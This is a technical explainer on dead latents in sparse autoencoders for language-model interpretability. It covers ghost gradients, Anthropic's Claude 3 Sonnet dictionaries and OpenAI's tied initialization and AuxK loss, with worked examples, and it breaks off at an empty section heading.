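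The team fixed the problem by multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead, so that with 10% dead the loss counts a tenth as much. This made ghost gradients consistently better and brought them level with resampling, with neither method clearly better when L0 was between 20 and 100. The scaling also explains the bug's effect. Lengthening the period in which all latents counted as dead, from 0 up to 100,000 steps, kept improving results with the original loss but not with the scaled one. Marking every latent as dead spreads the fixed output over the whole dictionary, which weakens the push on each latent much as the scaling does.

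I would not take the gradient's size as the full explanation, though.

Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so a uniformly larger gradient doesn't by itself produce a larger step. The size could still matter for the shared bias, where the ghost and ordinary gradients add up. It could also matter just after a latent revives, when large ghost gradients still in Adam's running average would shrink the latent's ordinary steps for a while. No one has tested which of these effects occur.

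The team removed the factor $\beta$ and saw almost no change in performance. This is unsurprising, because $\beta$ doesn't depend on how badly the SAE reconstructs the input. If $\theta$ is the angle between $G$ and $e$, then $\beta = 1 / (1.25 - \cos\theta)$, which is 0.8 at a right angle.

### Training failures

The exponential could also make training unstable. Google DeepMind's training runs occasionally diverged, and the team traced this to latents that counted as dead but then activated strongly. A pre-activation of $-3$ gives an exponential of 0.05, but a pre-activation of 20 gives nearly 500 million, and one of about 89 overflows 32-bit arithmetic. Divergence was more common when the team applied the loss to all latents at the start of training, as Anthropic's bug had done.

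The team fixed this by changing the function to $\exp(\min(z, 0))$. This changes nothing for latents that are really dead, but it keeps the output from exceeding 1 for those that the inactivity window has misclassified. The team saw no more divergence of this kind after the change. Misclassification is fairly likely with a window of 2 million tokens. By the earlier formula, a latent that activates once per million tokens has about a 14% chance of not activating in that window.

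Training with ghost gradients could also fail when the L1 penalty was very small, whereas training with resampling converged reliably. The team suggested that with such a small penalty, an SAE can reconstruct its input well using about a thousand latents that are nearly always on, while the ghost loss pushes all the others to stay alive. The team did not consider this failure serious, because SAEs trained with so small a penalty have far too many active latents to be interpretable.

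Resampling did relatively better on MLP neurons and ghost gradients did relatively better on MLP outputs, even though the outputs are only a linear map of the neurons plus a constant. This difference remains unexplained, but the Google DeepMind team thought that better tuning at each site might remove it. The team saw no compelling reason to switch to ghost gradients and kept resampling as its default.

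### Why Anthropic stopped

By then Anthropic had already changed its mind. In March 2024 it wrote that other changes to its training, including bug fixes, had lowered the loss, and that several earlier interventions no longer gave a meaningful improvement. It also added notices to its January and February items on ghost gradients, pointing readers to this update.

In April Anthropic published the new training recipe. It uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, counted over 10 million samples. Neither method lowered the loss further. With so few dead latents, ghost gradients could increase the number of live latents by at most about 1%, which would not justify doubling the compute.

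This suggests that ghost gradients had compensated in January for faults in a training setup that killed latents unnecessarily. It doesn't show that they had failed to revive latents. It is hard to tell which faults were responsible, because Anthropic changed many things at once and had not tested each change separately. The dead fraction also did not stay low at every scale. In May, Templeton and colleagues reported a dictionary of 34 million latents, most of which were dead.

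### Bloom's correction

A separate case shows how easily the fraction of dead latents can mislead. Soon after Anthropic's January note, Joseph Bloom, then in the research training programme MATS, released 12 SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. His earlier SAEs had about 50,000 latents and took around 20 hours to train on 1 billion tokens, with three rounds of resampling. The new ones had about 25,000 latents and took 3 hours to train on 300 million tokens. Between 80% and 86% of latents were alive in the four earliest layers, and 98% to 100% in the rest. Bloom attributed much of the improvement to ghost gradients.

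Someone then found an error in the code, which computed $\exp(\mathrm{ReLU}(z))$ instead of $\exp(z)$. When a latent's pre-activation is negative, the ReLU returns zero, so the exponential is 1 and its slope with respect to $z$ is zero. The encoder of a dead latent therefore got no gradient, which was the problem the exponential was meant to solve. The dead latents' decoder columns still got a gradient, but it was the same for all of them on any given input, and changing the decoder could not make a dead latent activate.

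After further experiments, Bloom concluded that the smaller dictionary had hidden the fault. He had halved the width when he thought ghost gradients were working, and smaller dictionaries have fewer dead latents anyway. For example, if a given model and training budget can keep about 25,000 latents alive, a dictionary of 50,000 would be half dead and one of 25,000 would have almost no dead latents, even without a remedy. Comparing runs with and without ghost gradients at the same width, or counting live latents instead of the dead fraction, would have exposed the error. Bloom also changed other things that may keep latents alive, including a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. He later found that a correct implementation did reduce the number of dead latents.

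The comparison between layers has a similar weakness. Bloom used the same L1 strength for all 12 SAEs, but GPT-2's activation vectors get longer in later layers. The squared error grows with the square of their length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the pressure towards sparsity was weaker in later layers. L0 rose from 12 in the first SAE to 71 in the tenth. The later dictionaries may have had fewer dead latents for this reason alone.

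Another researcher evaluated the SAEs and found 46% of latents alive in the second one, whereas Bloom had reported 83%. Both evaluations used text from the same collection, but the lower figure came from a sample of 8,192 tokens. Bloom replied that this sample was far too small, since many latents activate on fewer than one token in a thousand.

### Ghost gradients after 2024

Few researchers now use the original method. SAELens, the training library that grew out of Bloom's code, removed it in version 6 along with other rarely used or outdated options. The main successor to ghost gradients is AuxK, which Gao and colleagues describe as similar. It also trains dead latents on the residual, but without the exponential.

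Later papers may use the name for a modified method, which can confuse readers. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that "Ghost Grad" stopped the number of dead latents from growing and improved results on the paper's own benchmark. But its version of the loss selects inactive latents more strictly and has a fixed weight of 1/32, the weight that Gao and colleagues typically give AuxK. These results therefore aren't good evidence that the January 2024 algorithm works.

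Simon and colleagues more recently tested ghost gradients on ReLU SAEs with 8,192 latents, at L1 strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1. After 100,000 steps, ghost gradients had partly helped on some models with latents that died during training. Other latents were dead from the start because the average activation was far from zero, and ghost gradients did not fix these. Simon and colleagues suspect that such latents have pre-activations so negative that the exponential passes on almost no gradient, but they did not establish this.

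The scaling in step 2 complicates that explanation. If every dead latent's pre-activation falls by 10, every $g_i$ shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, but $\alpha$ grows by the same factor, so the gradient doesn't change. A latent's gradient is weak when its pre-activation is far below those of the other dead latents. A latent 10 below the rest gets about 1/22,000 of their gradient, so the method mostly helps the latents that are already closest to activating. The explanation could also hold more literally, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the exponential to zero below about $-104$. If every dead latent is that far down, $G$ is zero and rescaling can't recover a signal.

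## The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries: dead latents at production scale

By April 2024, Anthropic had a training recipe that kept the share of dead latents below 1% without any revival method. In May, it published three dictionaries trained with this recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead.

### The April recipe

The recipe trains a ReLU SAE with a modified L1 penalty:

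$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert v_i \rVert .$$

1. Multiply all activations by one constant so that their average length is $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is their number of dimensions. A given $\lambda$ then means roughly the same thing for models of different sizes.
2. Start each decoder column in a random direction with a fixed length between 0.05 and 1 (0.1 suits most cases). Start each encoder row as a copy of its column and all biases at zero.
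3. Train with Adam for about 200,000 steps of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, with a learning rate of about 0.00005. Cap the length of the gradient at 1.
4. Raise $\lambda$ from zero to its final value, usually 5, over the first 5% of training.
5. Lower the learning rate to zero over the last 20%.

Anthropic believed its most important change was to weight the penalty by column length, instead of fixing every column at unit length as in 2023. The bracket from the earlier gradient formula becomes $\lambda \lVert v_i \rVert - 2\, e \cdot v_i$, and both terms scale with the column's length. Whether training pushes a latent up or down therefore depends on the column's direction, not its length, so a latent with a short column is at no disadvantage.

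The gradual rise of $\lambda$ fits Anthropic's February hypothesis that the L1 penalty kills latents before they learn a useful direction. While $\lambda$ is near zero, a latent with a useless column is pushed only weakly in either direction, so it has some time to improve. The falling learning rate could help late in training, because small steps are less likely to push a working latent below zero on every input. But Anthropic did not test every change separately. Gao and colleagues later tested the copied encoder rows (tied initialization) in isolation, and most of the evidence on schedules comes from JumpReLU dictionaries.

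The new formula also no longer subtracts the shared bias $b$ from the encoder's input. The February account attributed a steady push on the weights that read from quiet neurons to this subtraction. Without it, the penalty's gradient on such a weight is proportional to $x_j$ instead of $x_j - b_j$, and $x_j$ is close to zero when neuron $j$ is quiet. This should help SAEs trained on MLP neurons. In the residual stream, some dimensions can have averages far from zero, so the push could return there. Anthropic does not report a test of this.

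Its published results come from models with one and four layers, at a width of 131,072. Anthropic says it also scaled the width to "single digit millions without issues" for transformers of various sizes, whereas the 2023 setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in wide dictionaries. It also warns that the initial reconstruction error grows with width, which might cause problems in a wide enough dictionary.

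### The Sonnet results

Templeton and colleagues trained their three SAEs on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, with $\lambda = 5$. Each SAE averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dead fractions below are approximate and were measured on a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training.

| Width | Dead | Live latents | Cost per live latent, relative to no deaths |
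|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1.02 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.54 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.86 |

The last column compares each dictionary with a fully live one trained with the same compute. It does not compare the three runs with one another, because that comparison would also depend on how long each run trained.

The widest dictionary has by far the most live latents, but the gain per added latent falls as width grows. Going from 1 million to 4 million latents adds 3.1 million, and the live count rises by 54% of that number. Going from 4 million to 34 million adds 29.4 million, and the live count rises by only 31% of that number. In both steps the live count grows roughly as the width to the power 0.7, so doubling the width adds about 60% more live latents. Three rounded figures can't establish a law, but they suggest that the gain declines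 steadily rather than collapsing at some width.

Some of the 65% may be rare rather than dead. With fewer than 300 latents active per token, 10 million tokens produce at most 3 billion activations, or about 90 per latent in the widest dictionary. That is enough to detect an average latent, but frequencies are very uneven, and the sample could easily miss a latent that activates once in 10 million tokens. Such latents could plausibly exist in this dictionary, since Templeton and colleagues found latents in it for concepts whose names occur about that rarely. A latent usually responds to more than the bare name, though, so it's hard to say how many live latents the count missed. A sample of 100 million tokens would have removed most of this uncertainty.

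### Why wider dictionaries have more dead latents

One explanation is that a wider dictionary has to learn rarer concepts, which give each latent fewer training examples. This is the only explanation with direct evidence from Sonnet, and that evidence is correlational. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which of them had a latent. Concepts that were common in the training data usually had one, and rare concepts usually didn't. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest dictionary, that frequency is about once in 12 million tokens.

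If each latent needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. But as compute increased in Anthropic's sweeps, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, which left less data per latent. Google DeepMind's open dictionaries for Gemma 2 show the same pattern. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used 4 billion tokens to train dictionaries with 16,384 latents and 16 billion for those with about a million. That is about 244,000 tokens per latent in the smaller dictionaries and 15,000 in the larger ones.

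The correlation shows what the live latents represent, but it doesn't explain why the others died. A shortage of common concepts need not leave latents unused, because a spare latent can represent part of a common concept instead of a rare one. This happened often in the Sonnet dictionaries. For example, a San Francisco latent in the narrowest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the widest.

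Smaller experiments show that the dead fraction can rise with width when the data stays the same. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, trained TopK SAEs of six widths on the same 50,000 vectors, with 32 latents active on each vector. The share of latents that activated on at least one vector fell from 73% at a width of 2,048 to 14% at 65,536, although their number rose from 1,497 to 9,228, about 44% per doubling. Activations were counted on the training vectors, so the remaining latents had no input to learn from. But every explanation considered here predicts that the share would fall, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

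The Gemma 2 2B results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) allow a slightly sharper test. The table below gives the share of JumpReLU latents that activated on the evaluation data.

| L0 (approximate) | Width 4,096 | Width 16,384 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62% | 41% | 22% |
| 40 | 76% | 52% | 27% |
| 80 | 88% | 51% | 24% |
| 640 | 26% | 7% | 2% |

The live share falls from 62% to 51% between the two narrower dictionaries, and from 41% to 24% between the two wider ones. A lack of examples alone should not cause these drops, because quadrupling both the width and L0 leaves the average latent activating about as often. If all the runs used the same amount of data, extra width must also hurt in some other way.

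The bottom row, at an L0 of about 640, suggests one possible explanation. Every width has between 1,050 and 1,150 live latents, which fits Google DeepMind's earlier suggestion that, with little pressure towards sparsity, about a thousand frequently active latents can do nearly all of the reconstruction. Further latents then have little left to explain. The Sonnet dictionaries differ in that they left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, but a latent can still die if others already cover the inputs it responds to.

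A wide dictionary also doesn't have to have this many dead latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that only 7% of latents were dead at the end of training in OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. The rarity of concepts alone can't explain why 35% were dead in a Sonnet dictionary a quarter as wide, unless Sonnet's activations or training data were very different. The training method is the more obvious difference, since OpenAI used TopK and an added loss for dead latents.

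### Did training stop too soon?

A second explanation is that the widest run ended before its latents had finished developing. Templeton and colleagues chose its number of steps to minimize the loss for a fixed compute budget, and such a run normally stops while more training would still lower the loss. They don't say that they chose the length of the other two runs this way, so this explanation may not account for the 4-million-latent dictionary, which was already 35% dead.

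Latents sometimes become active late in training. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found that when $k$ was fixed from the start, some latents did not activate until halfway through training. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) measured how much data its SAEs needed before 90% of their latents were alive. Some of its runs never reached 90%, and dead latents were especially hard to recover in the sparsest models.

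But these SAEs had ways of reviving latents that were missing from the Sonnet SAEs. They used TopK, and the weather study also added a loss for dead latents. The Sonnet SAEs had a ReLU, no revival loss and no subtracted bias, so a latent whose pre-activation was negative on every input could not recover however long training ran. Further training could have helped only latents that still activated occasionally, and it might have killed some of those, since Bricken and colleagues found that longer training turned more of their rarest latents into dead ones.

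Choosing a run by its loss also does little to avoid dead latents. Anthropic had seen cases where halving the width and training for twice as long, which takes the same compute, changed the squared error by less than 1%. If the two losses are nearly equal, the run with the lower loss may well have far more dead latents. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have fewer dead latents, but across their three Sonnet widths, the loss fell as the dead fraction rose.

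### Poor starting directions

A third explanation is that random starting directions align well with few inputs, and adding more directions helps very little. Among $n$ random directions in $m$ dimensions, the one closest to a given input has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2 \ln n / m}$ with it. For $m = 4{,}096$, this is 0.08 with a million directions and 0.09 with 34 million. Real activations don't fill the space evenly, so the best match will be closer than this, but a latent in the wider dictionary must still turn almost as far to align with an input, and it competes with more latents for each one.

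The starting lengths could also cause trouble, as Anthropic warned. Suppose that each decoder column has length $c$, each encoder row is a copy of its column and all biases are zero. A latent with direction $u$ is then active on about half of all inputs, where it adds $c^2 (u \cdot x)\, u$ to the reconstruction. Averaging over random directions and adding up all $n$ latents gives

$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{n c^2}{2m}\, x .$$

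With $m = 4{,}096$ and $c = 0.1$, the initial reconstruction is about 1.3 times the input at the narrowest Sonnet width, 5 times at the middle width and 41 times at the widest. The residual therefore points almost directly away from the input, so $e \cdot v_i$ is negative for nearly every active latent, and training lowers their activations all at once. Some may fall so far that they never activate again.

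Anthropic hasn't published the number of dimensions in Sonnet's residual stream or the starting length it used, so these figures are only an illustration. To start with a reconstruction of about the right size, the widest dictionary would need $c \approx 0.016$, which is below the range in the April recipe. He and colleagues set the length to $\sqrt{2m/n}$, which makes the factor in the formula exactly 1 at any width. Their SAEs keep only the highest pre-activations, so the reconstruction starts out somewhat smaller. They had few problems with dead latents, but their widest dictionary has only 131,072 latents, so we can't tell whether this starting length would have prevented dead latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

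### The gap between April and May

Anthropic did not explain in anything it published with the Sonnet results why the fraction of dead latents rose from under 1% to 65%. Its researchers wrote only that they expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents.

The change of model can't be the whole reason, since only 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million-latent dictionary on Sonnet. The dead share rises sharply between 1 million and 4 million latents, which seems to contradict the April statement that widths in the single-digit millions worked without issues. But Anthropic may have been judging by the loss. Alongside that statement, it said the loss kept falling as width grew, and this was also true on Sonnet. It gave the figure of under 1% dead for its recipe in general, without saying which widths it had counted.

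Training length and learning rate may also have differed. The April defaults are 200,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.00005, but Anthropic adjusted both as its runs grew. Training 4 million latents on a small model with the April defaults would show whether width alone causes the deaths. Training the same width on Sonnet with different amounts of data would test the role of rarity. The Sonnet paper reports neither experiment.

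### What the dead latents cost

If the widest Sonnet run used ordinary SAE code, about 65% of the arithmetic at the end of the run went to dead latents. The share over the whole run could be lower, because some of these latents were presumably useful before they died. Templeton and colleagues did not publish how the dead fraction changed during training.

Each latent has $m$ encoder weights and $m$ decoder weights. Training with Adam usually keeps four numbers in memory for each weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. In 32-bit precision and with $m = 4{,}096$, that makes about 131 kilobytes per latent. The 21.8 million dead latents would take up 2.9 terabytes, enough to fill 36 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

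A dictionary this large doesn't fit on one accelerator, so Anthropic used tensor parallelism, in which each accelerator holds part of the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues did the same for all but their narrowest dictionaries, because tensor parallelism needs little communication between devices. The alternative is to give every device a full copy of the SAE and a different part of the data, but then the devices must exchange gradients for all the weights, including those of dead latents. With tensor parallelism, dead latents mainly increase the number of devices needed.

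Other resources used in training don't depend on width. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, and a single site in Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes for 8 billion tokens. Halving the width of every dictionary wouldn't have reduced this storage. They also found that in small SAEs, moving data onto the chips took longer than updating the weights. Resources used per live latent therefore overstate the waste in narrow dictionaries, where extra latents add little to the total. The measure is a better guide for very wide dictionaries, where arithmetic accounts for most of that total.

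Dead latents also leave the dictionary without concepts it might have found. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary. If the relation between frequency and live latents held, a fully live dictionary of 34 million would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 34 million tokens, instead of once in 12 million. This estimate is optimistic because revived latents might duplicate existing ones or split common concepts further.

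Reviving every dead latent would also probably leave most of Sonnet's concepts without their own latents. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of them. They expected that finding a full set for every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself. However, several latents may together represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" can together identify New York City.

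Dead latents do almost no harm after training, because users can delete their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns before using the dictionary. The reconstruction is unchanged on every input where those latents would have been inactive. Deleting them would shrink the widest Sonnet dictionary by 65%, leaving researchers less to store, search and label. The main risk is deleting a latent that was inactive on the sample but would have responded to other inputs. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, yet many latents also responded to images, so it makes sense to check for activations on the kind of data the dictionary will be used for.

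### Later large dictionaries

Since 2024, several groups have released large sets of dictionaries, but they have published little about dead latents. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and its main release has more than 30 million latents. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

| Dictionaries | Widths | Data used to measure activation | Reported dead fraction |
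|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 1 million to 34 million | 10 million tokens | 2% to 65% |
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | 16,384 to 1 million | 20 million tokens | None; histograms only |
| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | 32,768 and 131,072 | No window given with the claim | "Rarely an issue" |
| Gemma Scope 2, single-layer SAEs (McDougall and colleagues) | 16,000 to 1 million | 51 million tokens | None; histograms only |
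| Gemma Scope 2, crosscoders | 64,000 to 1 million | None given | None |
| Gemma Scope 2, cross-layer transcoders | 256,000 and 512,000 | None given | None |

Gemma Scope's histograms of activation frequency show that most latents activate less often as the width grows, which the rarity explanation predicts. But these histograms may leave out latents that never activated, so they can't replace a count of them. The weights are public, so anyone with enough compute could make that count.

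The missing figures matter because these projects use so much compute. Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If all of that went into the SAEs, every 10% of latents that were dead would waste about 2% of GPT-3's training compute. He et al. left out a revival loss because dead latents were so rarely a problem, which is plausible at their widths. Anthropic had reported under 1% dead latents with a similar initialization and learning-rate schedule, and only 2% in a Sonnet dictionary eight times as wide as He et al.'s widest.

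The last two rows of the table are designs that Anthropic introduced to study several layers of a model at once. A crosscoder reconstructs activations from more than one layer with a single set of latents. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of the model's MLP blocks from their inputs, and each latent can contribute to several layers. A dead latent wastes more memory in these designs because it has a decoder column for each layer. With 26 layers, a latent could have 26 decoder columns and one encoder row, which would take more than 13 times as much memory as a latent in an ordinary SAE.

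McDougall and colleagues saved training time by building their multi-layer dictionaries from latents they had already trained in single-layer SAEs. They went through the layers in order and skipped latents that closely resembled ones already picked from an earlier layer. During further training, the decoder columns of a crosscoder stayed fairly close to where they started. The method should also reduce the number of dead latents, since each latent starts in a direction that has already proved useful. Without dead fractions for these models, it's unclear how well this works.

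A dictionary with few dead latents can still waste capacity on duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several designs on the small language model Pythia-160M and counted both dead and duplicate latents. At an L0 of about 32, its ReLU dictionaries had about one dead latent on average but 247 duplicates. Another design, MP-SAE, had no dead latents but 874 duplicates, which left 72% of its dictionary usable. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of Gemma Scope's 30 million latents probably overlap.

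## The GPT-4 dictionaries: tied initialization and the AuxK loss

In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's Sonnet results, OpenAI published dictionaries for GPT-4. The widest has 16 million latents, only 7% of which were dead at the end of training. Gao and colleagues credit this to tied initialization, which starts each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column, and to AuxK, an added loss that trains dead latents on the reconstruction error.

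### The experiment

The team trained TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, GPT-4, and a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They took activations from layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and from five-sixths of the way through the other models. They subtracted the average of each activation vector's own entries from that vector, then scaled the result to length 1. This differs from mean-centering, which subtracts the average vector over the whole dataset. The shared bias $b$ is closer to mean-centering because it starts at the geometric median of a sample of the data (the point with the smallest total distance to the sampled vectors).

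Each latent's pre-activation is $z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b)$. The team usually left out the encoder bias, which made no difference to the final error. They used Adam with a constant learning rate, mostly in batches of 131,072 tokens, so a window of 10 million tokens lasts only 76 steps. They split the widest dictionary into 512 parts across accelerators and trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

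Without an L1 penalty, nothing in the loss directly pushes activations towards zero, but latents can still die because their pre-activations don't rank in the top $k$. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues noted that the highest pre-activation outside the top $k$ is almost always well above zero. A latent in these dictionaries can therefore have a positive pre-activation on many inputs and never activate, which is the dead-by-TopK case from the first section.

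### Tied initialization

The method starts each latent with a random direction $u_i$, setting its decoder column to $u_i$ and its encoder row to $c\,u_i$ for some length $c$. Training then updates the two separately. Anthropic's April recipe, published at about the same time, starts its latents the same way.

Gao and colleagues report that this helps but don't explain why. The gradient formulas suggest a reason. When latent $i$ is active on an input, the gradient raises or lowers its pre-activation there according to the sign of $e \cdot v_i$, the part of the residual that lies along its column. Writing out the residual gives

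$$e \cdot v_i = (x - b) \cdot v_i \;-\; f_i \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, v_j \cdot v_i ,$$

where the sum runs over the other active latents.

Suppose first that the column is random and unrelated to the row. The row alone determines which inputs activate the latent, so the column's direction is unrelated to those inputs. The first and last terms therefore average to zero, which leaves $-f_i$. The latent adds an irrelevant vector to the reconstruction, and its first gradient step lowers its pre-activation on the inputs that activated it. The step also turns the column towards the residual, which would eventually make the latent useful. But if the latent drops out of the top $k$ on every input before then, it gets no further gradient.

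With tied initialization, a latent's encoder row and decoder column share a direction, so $(x - b) \cdot v_i$ equals $f_i / c$. If $c$ is below 1 and the active columns overlap little, $e \cdot v_i$ is positive. The first gradient step then strengthens the latent on inputs that already contain its direction.

For example, let $x - b = (3, 1)$ and let the only active latent have encoder row $(0.5, 0)$, so its activation is $f_i = 1.5$. With the tied column $v_i = (1, 0)$, the residual is $e = (1.5, 1)$ and $e \cdot v_i = 1.5$, which pushes the activation up. With the column $(0, 1)$, the residual is $(3, -0.5)$ and the product is $-0.5$. With $(0, -1)$, the residual is $(3, 2.5)$ and the product is $-2.5$. Both of these columns push the activation down, and the average of their products is $-1.5$, or $-f_i$.

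In a test with about 128,000 latents on GPT-2 small, tying the directions lowered the reconstruction error substantially. The team also chose the starting length $c$ so that the reconstruction starts out as long as the input, which had no effect when the directions were tied and hurt slightly when they were not. By the reasoning above, $c$ should matter too, since a value above 1 can reverse the sign. Probably training corrects a wrong length within a few steps, while a wrong direction in hundreds of dimensions takes much longer.

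In wide ReLU dictionaries, this initialization can make the initial reconstruction too large. TopK also avoids that problem, because only $k$ latents contribute regardless of the dictionary's width. In an infinitely wide dictionary, the initialization would be optimal, because for any input the top $k$ latents would have columns pointing exactly along it. Real dictionaries are far from that limit. Among 2 million random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space, the closest to a given input has a cosine similarity of only about 0.19 with it.

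Some earlier SAEs, including those of Cunningham and colleagues in 2023, kept the encoder and decoder weights tied throughout training, which is more restrictive than tying them only at initialization. Suppose two concepts have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. If a latent for the first concept has its encoder row tied to its decoder column at $(1, 0)$, its pre-activation is 0.6 whenever the second concept appears alone. If the row can move to $(1, -0.75)$ while the column stays at $(1, 0)$, the pre-activation is still 1 for the first concept but 0 for the second, and the latent still reconstructs the first concept correctly. Permanent tying would not revive dead latents, because an inactive latent's encoder and decoder gradients are both zero.

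### The AuxK loss

Tied initialization acts once, before training. AuxK acts at every step at which some latents are dead:

1. Flag every latent that has not activated in the last 10 million tokens.
2. On each token, pick the $k_{\text{aux}}$ flagged latents with the highest pre-activations. For GPT-2 small, $k_{\text{aux}}$ is 512.
3. Add up their columns, weighted by their pre-activations: $\hat{e} = \sum_i z_i v_i$.
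4. Compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$, where $e$ is the residual that the live latents leave.
5. Add $\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ to the ordinary loss, with $\alpha = 1/32$.

Gao and colleagues also normalize the AuxK loss separately for each token, because the size of the residuals changes during training. They set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two close to half the model's dimension, and found that neither $k_{\text{aux}}$ nor $\alpha$ needed careful tuning.

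For a dead latent among those picked, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i} = -2\alpha\,(e - \hat{e}) \cdot v_i, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v_i} = -2\alpha\, z_i\,(e - \hat{e}).$$

These are the ordinary gradients without the L1 term, with $e - \hat{e}$ in place of $e$. In effect, the dead latents form a second TopK autoencoder that trains on the errors of the first.

AuxK has the same target as ghost gradients but doesn't need their exponential or rescaling. It picks the best-matching dead latents for each token, so different tokens train different latents, and even a very wide dictionary gets good coverage. If 90% of 2 million latents are dead, AuxK still picks each of them about 36 times on average in a batch of 131,072 tokens, though surely very unevenly.

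Without the rescaling, AuxK gives a weaker guarantee that dead latents will revive. Ghost gradients raise the pre-activation of a latent that points in a useful direction until it activates, whereas AuxK stops doing so once the dead latents match the residual. If the live latents have larger pre-activations on the same inputs, a dead latent can fit the residual well and still not reach the top $k$.

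AuxK increases compute by about 10%, whereas Anthropic estimated that ghost gradients double it. The encoder step uses most of the compute in OpenAI's code, and AuxK reuses the pre-activations that this step has already computed for every latent. The only extra work is selecting 512 latents, decoding them and computing the corresponding gradients.

At large scale, the added loss was very occasionally NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). A single NaN would spread to the weights and ruin the run, so the code sets the added loss to zero when this happens. The paper doesn't identify the cause.

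When the 10-million-token window misclassifies a very rare latent as dead, AuxK trains it on whatever residuals it matches best. This changes the latent less than resampling, which would overwrite it. The team regards one in 10 million as roughly the minimum latent density under this rule, although the AuxK loss's small weight may let some latents fall lower. They counted activations over 15 million tokens and found a single broad peak of densities, without the separate cluster of ultralow-density latents that Bricken and colleagues had seen.

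### One step by hand

This example reuses the inputs $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ from the earlier examples, with $k = 1$ and $b$ fixed at zero. Latent 1 has row and column $(1, 0)$, so its pre-activations are 3 and 1. Latent 2 has the column $(0, 1)$ and a short parallel row, $(0, 0.3)$, so its pre-activations are 0.3 and 0.9. Latent 1 has the larger pre-activation on both inputs, so only it activates, leaving residuals of $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$. Latent 2 never activates, and we assume the code has flagged it as dead.

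AuxK uses only latent 2 to reconstruct the residuals. Its outputs are $(0, 0.3)$ and $(0, 0.9)$, leaving errors of $(0, 0.7)$ and $(0, 2.1)$. Before weighting, the gradients on latent 2's pre-activation are $-1.4$ and $-4.2$. Multiplying each by its input and averaging gives $(-4.2, -7.0)$ for the encoder row, which the AuxK weight of 1/32 reduces to $(-0.13, -0.22)$.

A plain gradient step of size 0.03 would move the row to about $(0.004, 0.307)$ and raise the pre-activation on the second input from 0.90 to 0.92, still short of latent 1's score of 1. But Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size. If latent 2 has no gradient history, the first Adam step moves each entry of the row by the full 0.03, to $(0.03, 0.33)$. The pre-activation on the second input becomes $0.03 + 0.99 = 1.02$, and latent 2 takes the place. Latent 1's row gets no gradient in this step, because neither residual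 has any component along its column. The squared error on the second input falls from 9 to about 4.9, and the ordinary loss can train latent 2 from there. (Per-token normalization would change the sizes of the gradients but not their signs, so Adam would take the same step.)

As the example shows, the weight of 1/32 matters less than it seems to, because a long-dead latent gets its only gradient from AuxK and Adam cancels the weight. This fits the finding that training was not very sensitive to $\alpha$. The cancellation is weaker for a latent that has only just died, because Adam's average of squared gradients decays slowly. After the 76 steps of the inactivity window, the average is still at 93% of its old value, so the first AuxK updates are small compared with that latent's earlier ones. The old gradients' contribution takes about 5,000 steps, or 650 million tokens, to fall below 1% of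 its original size.

### What each measure contributes

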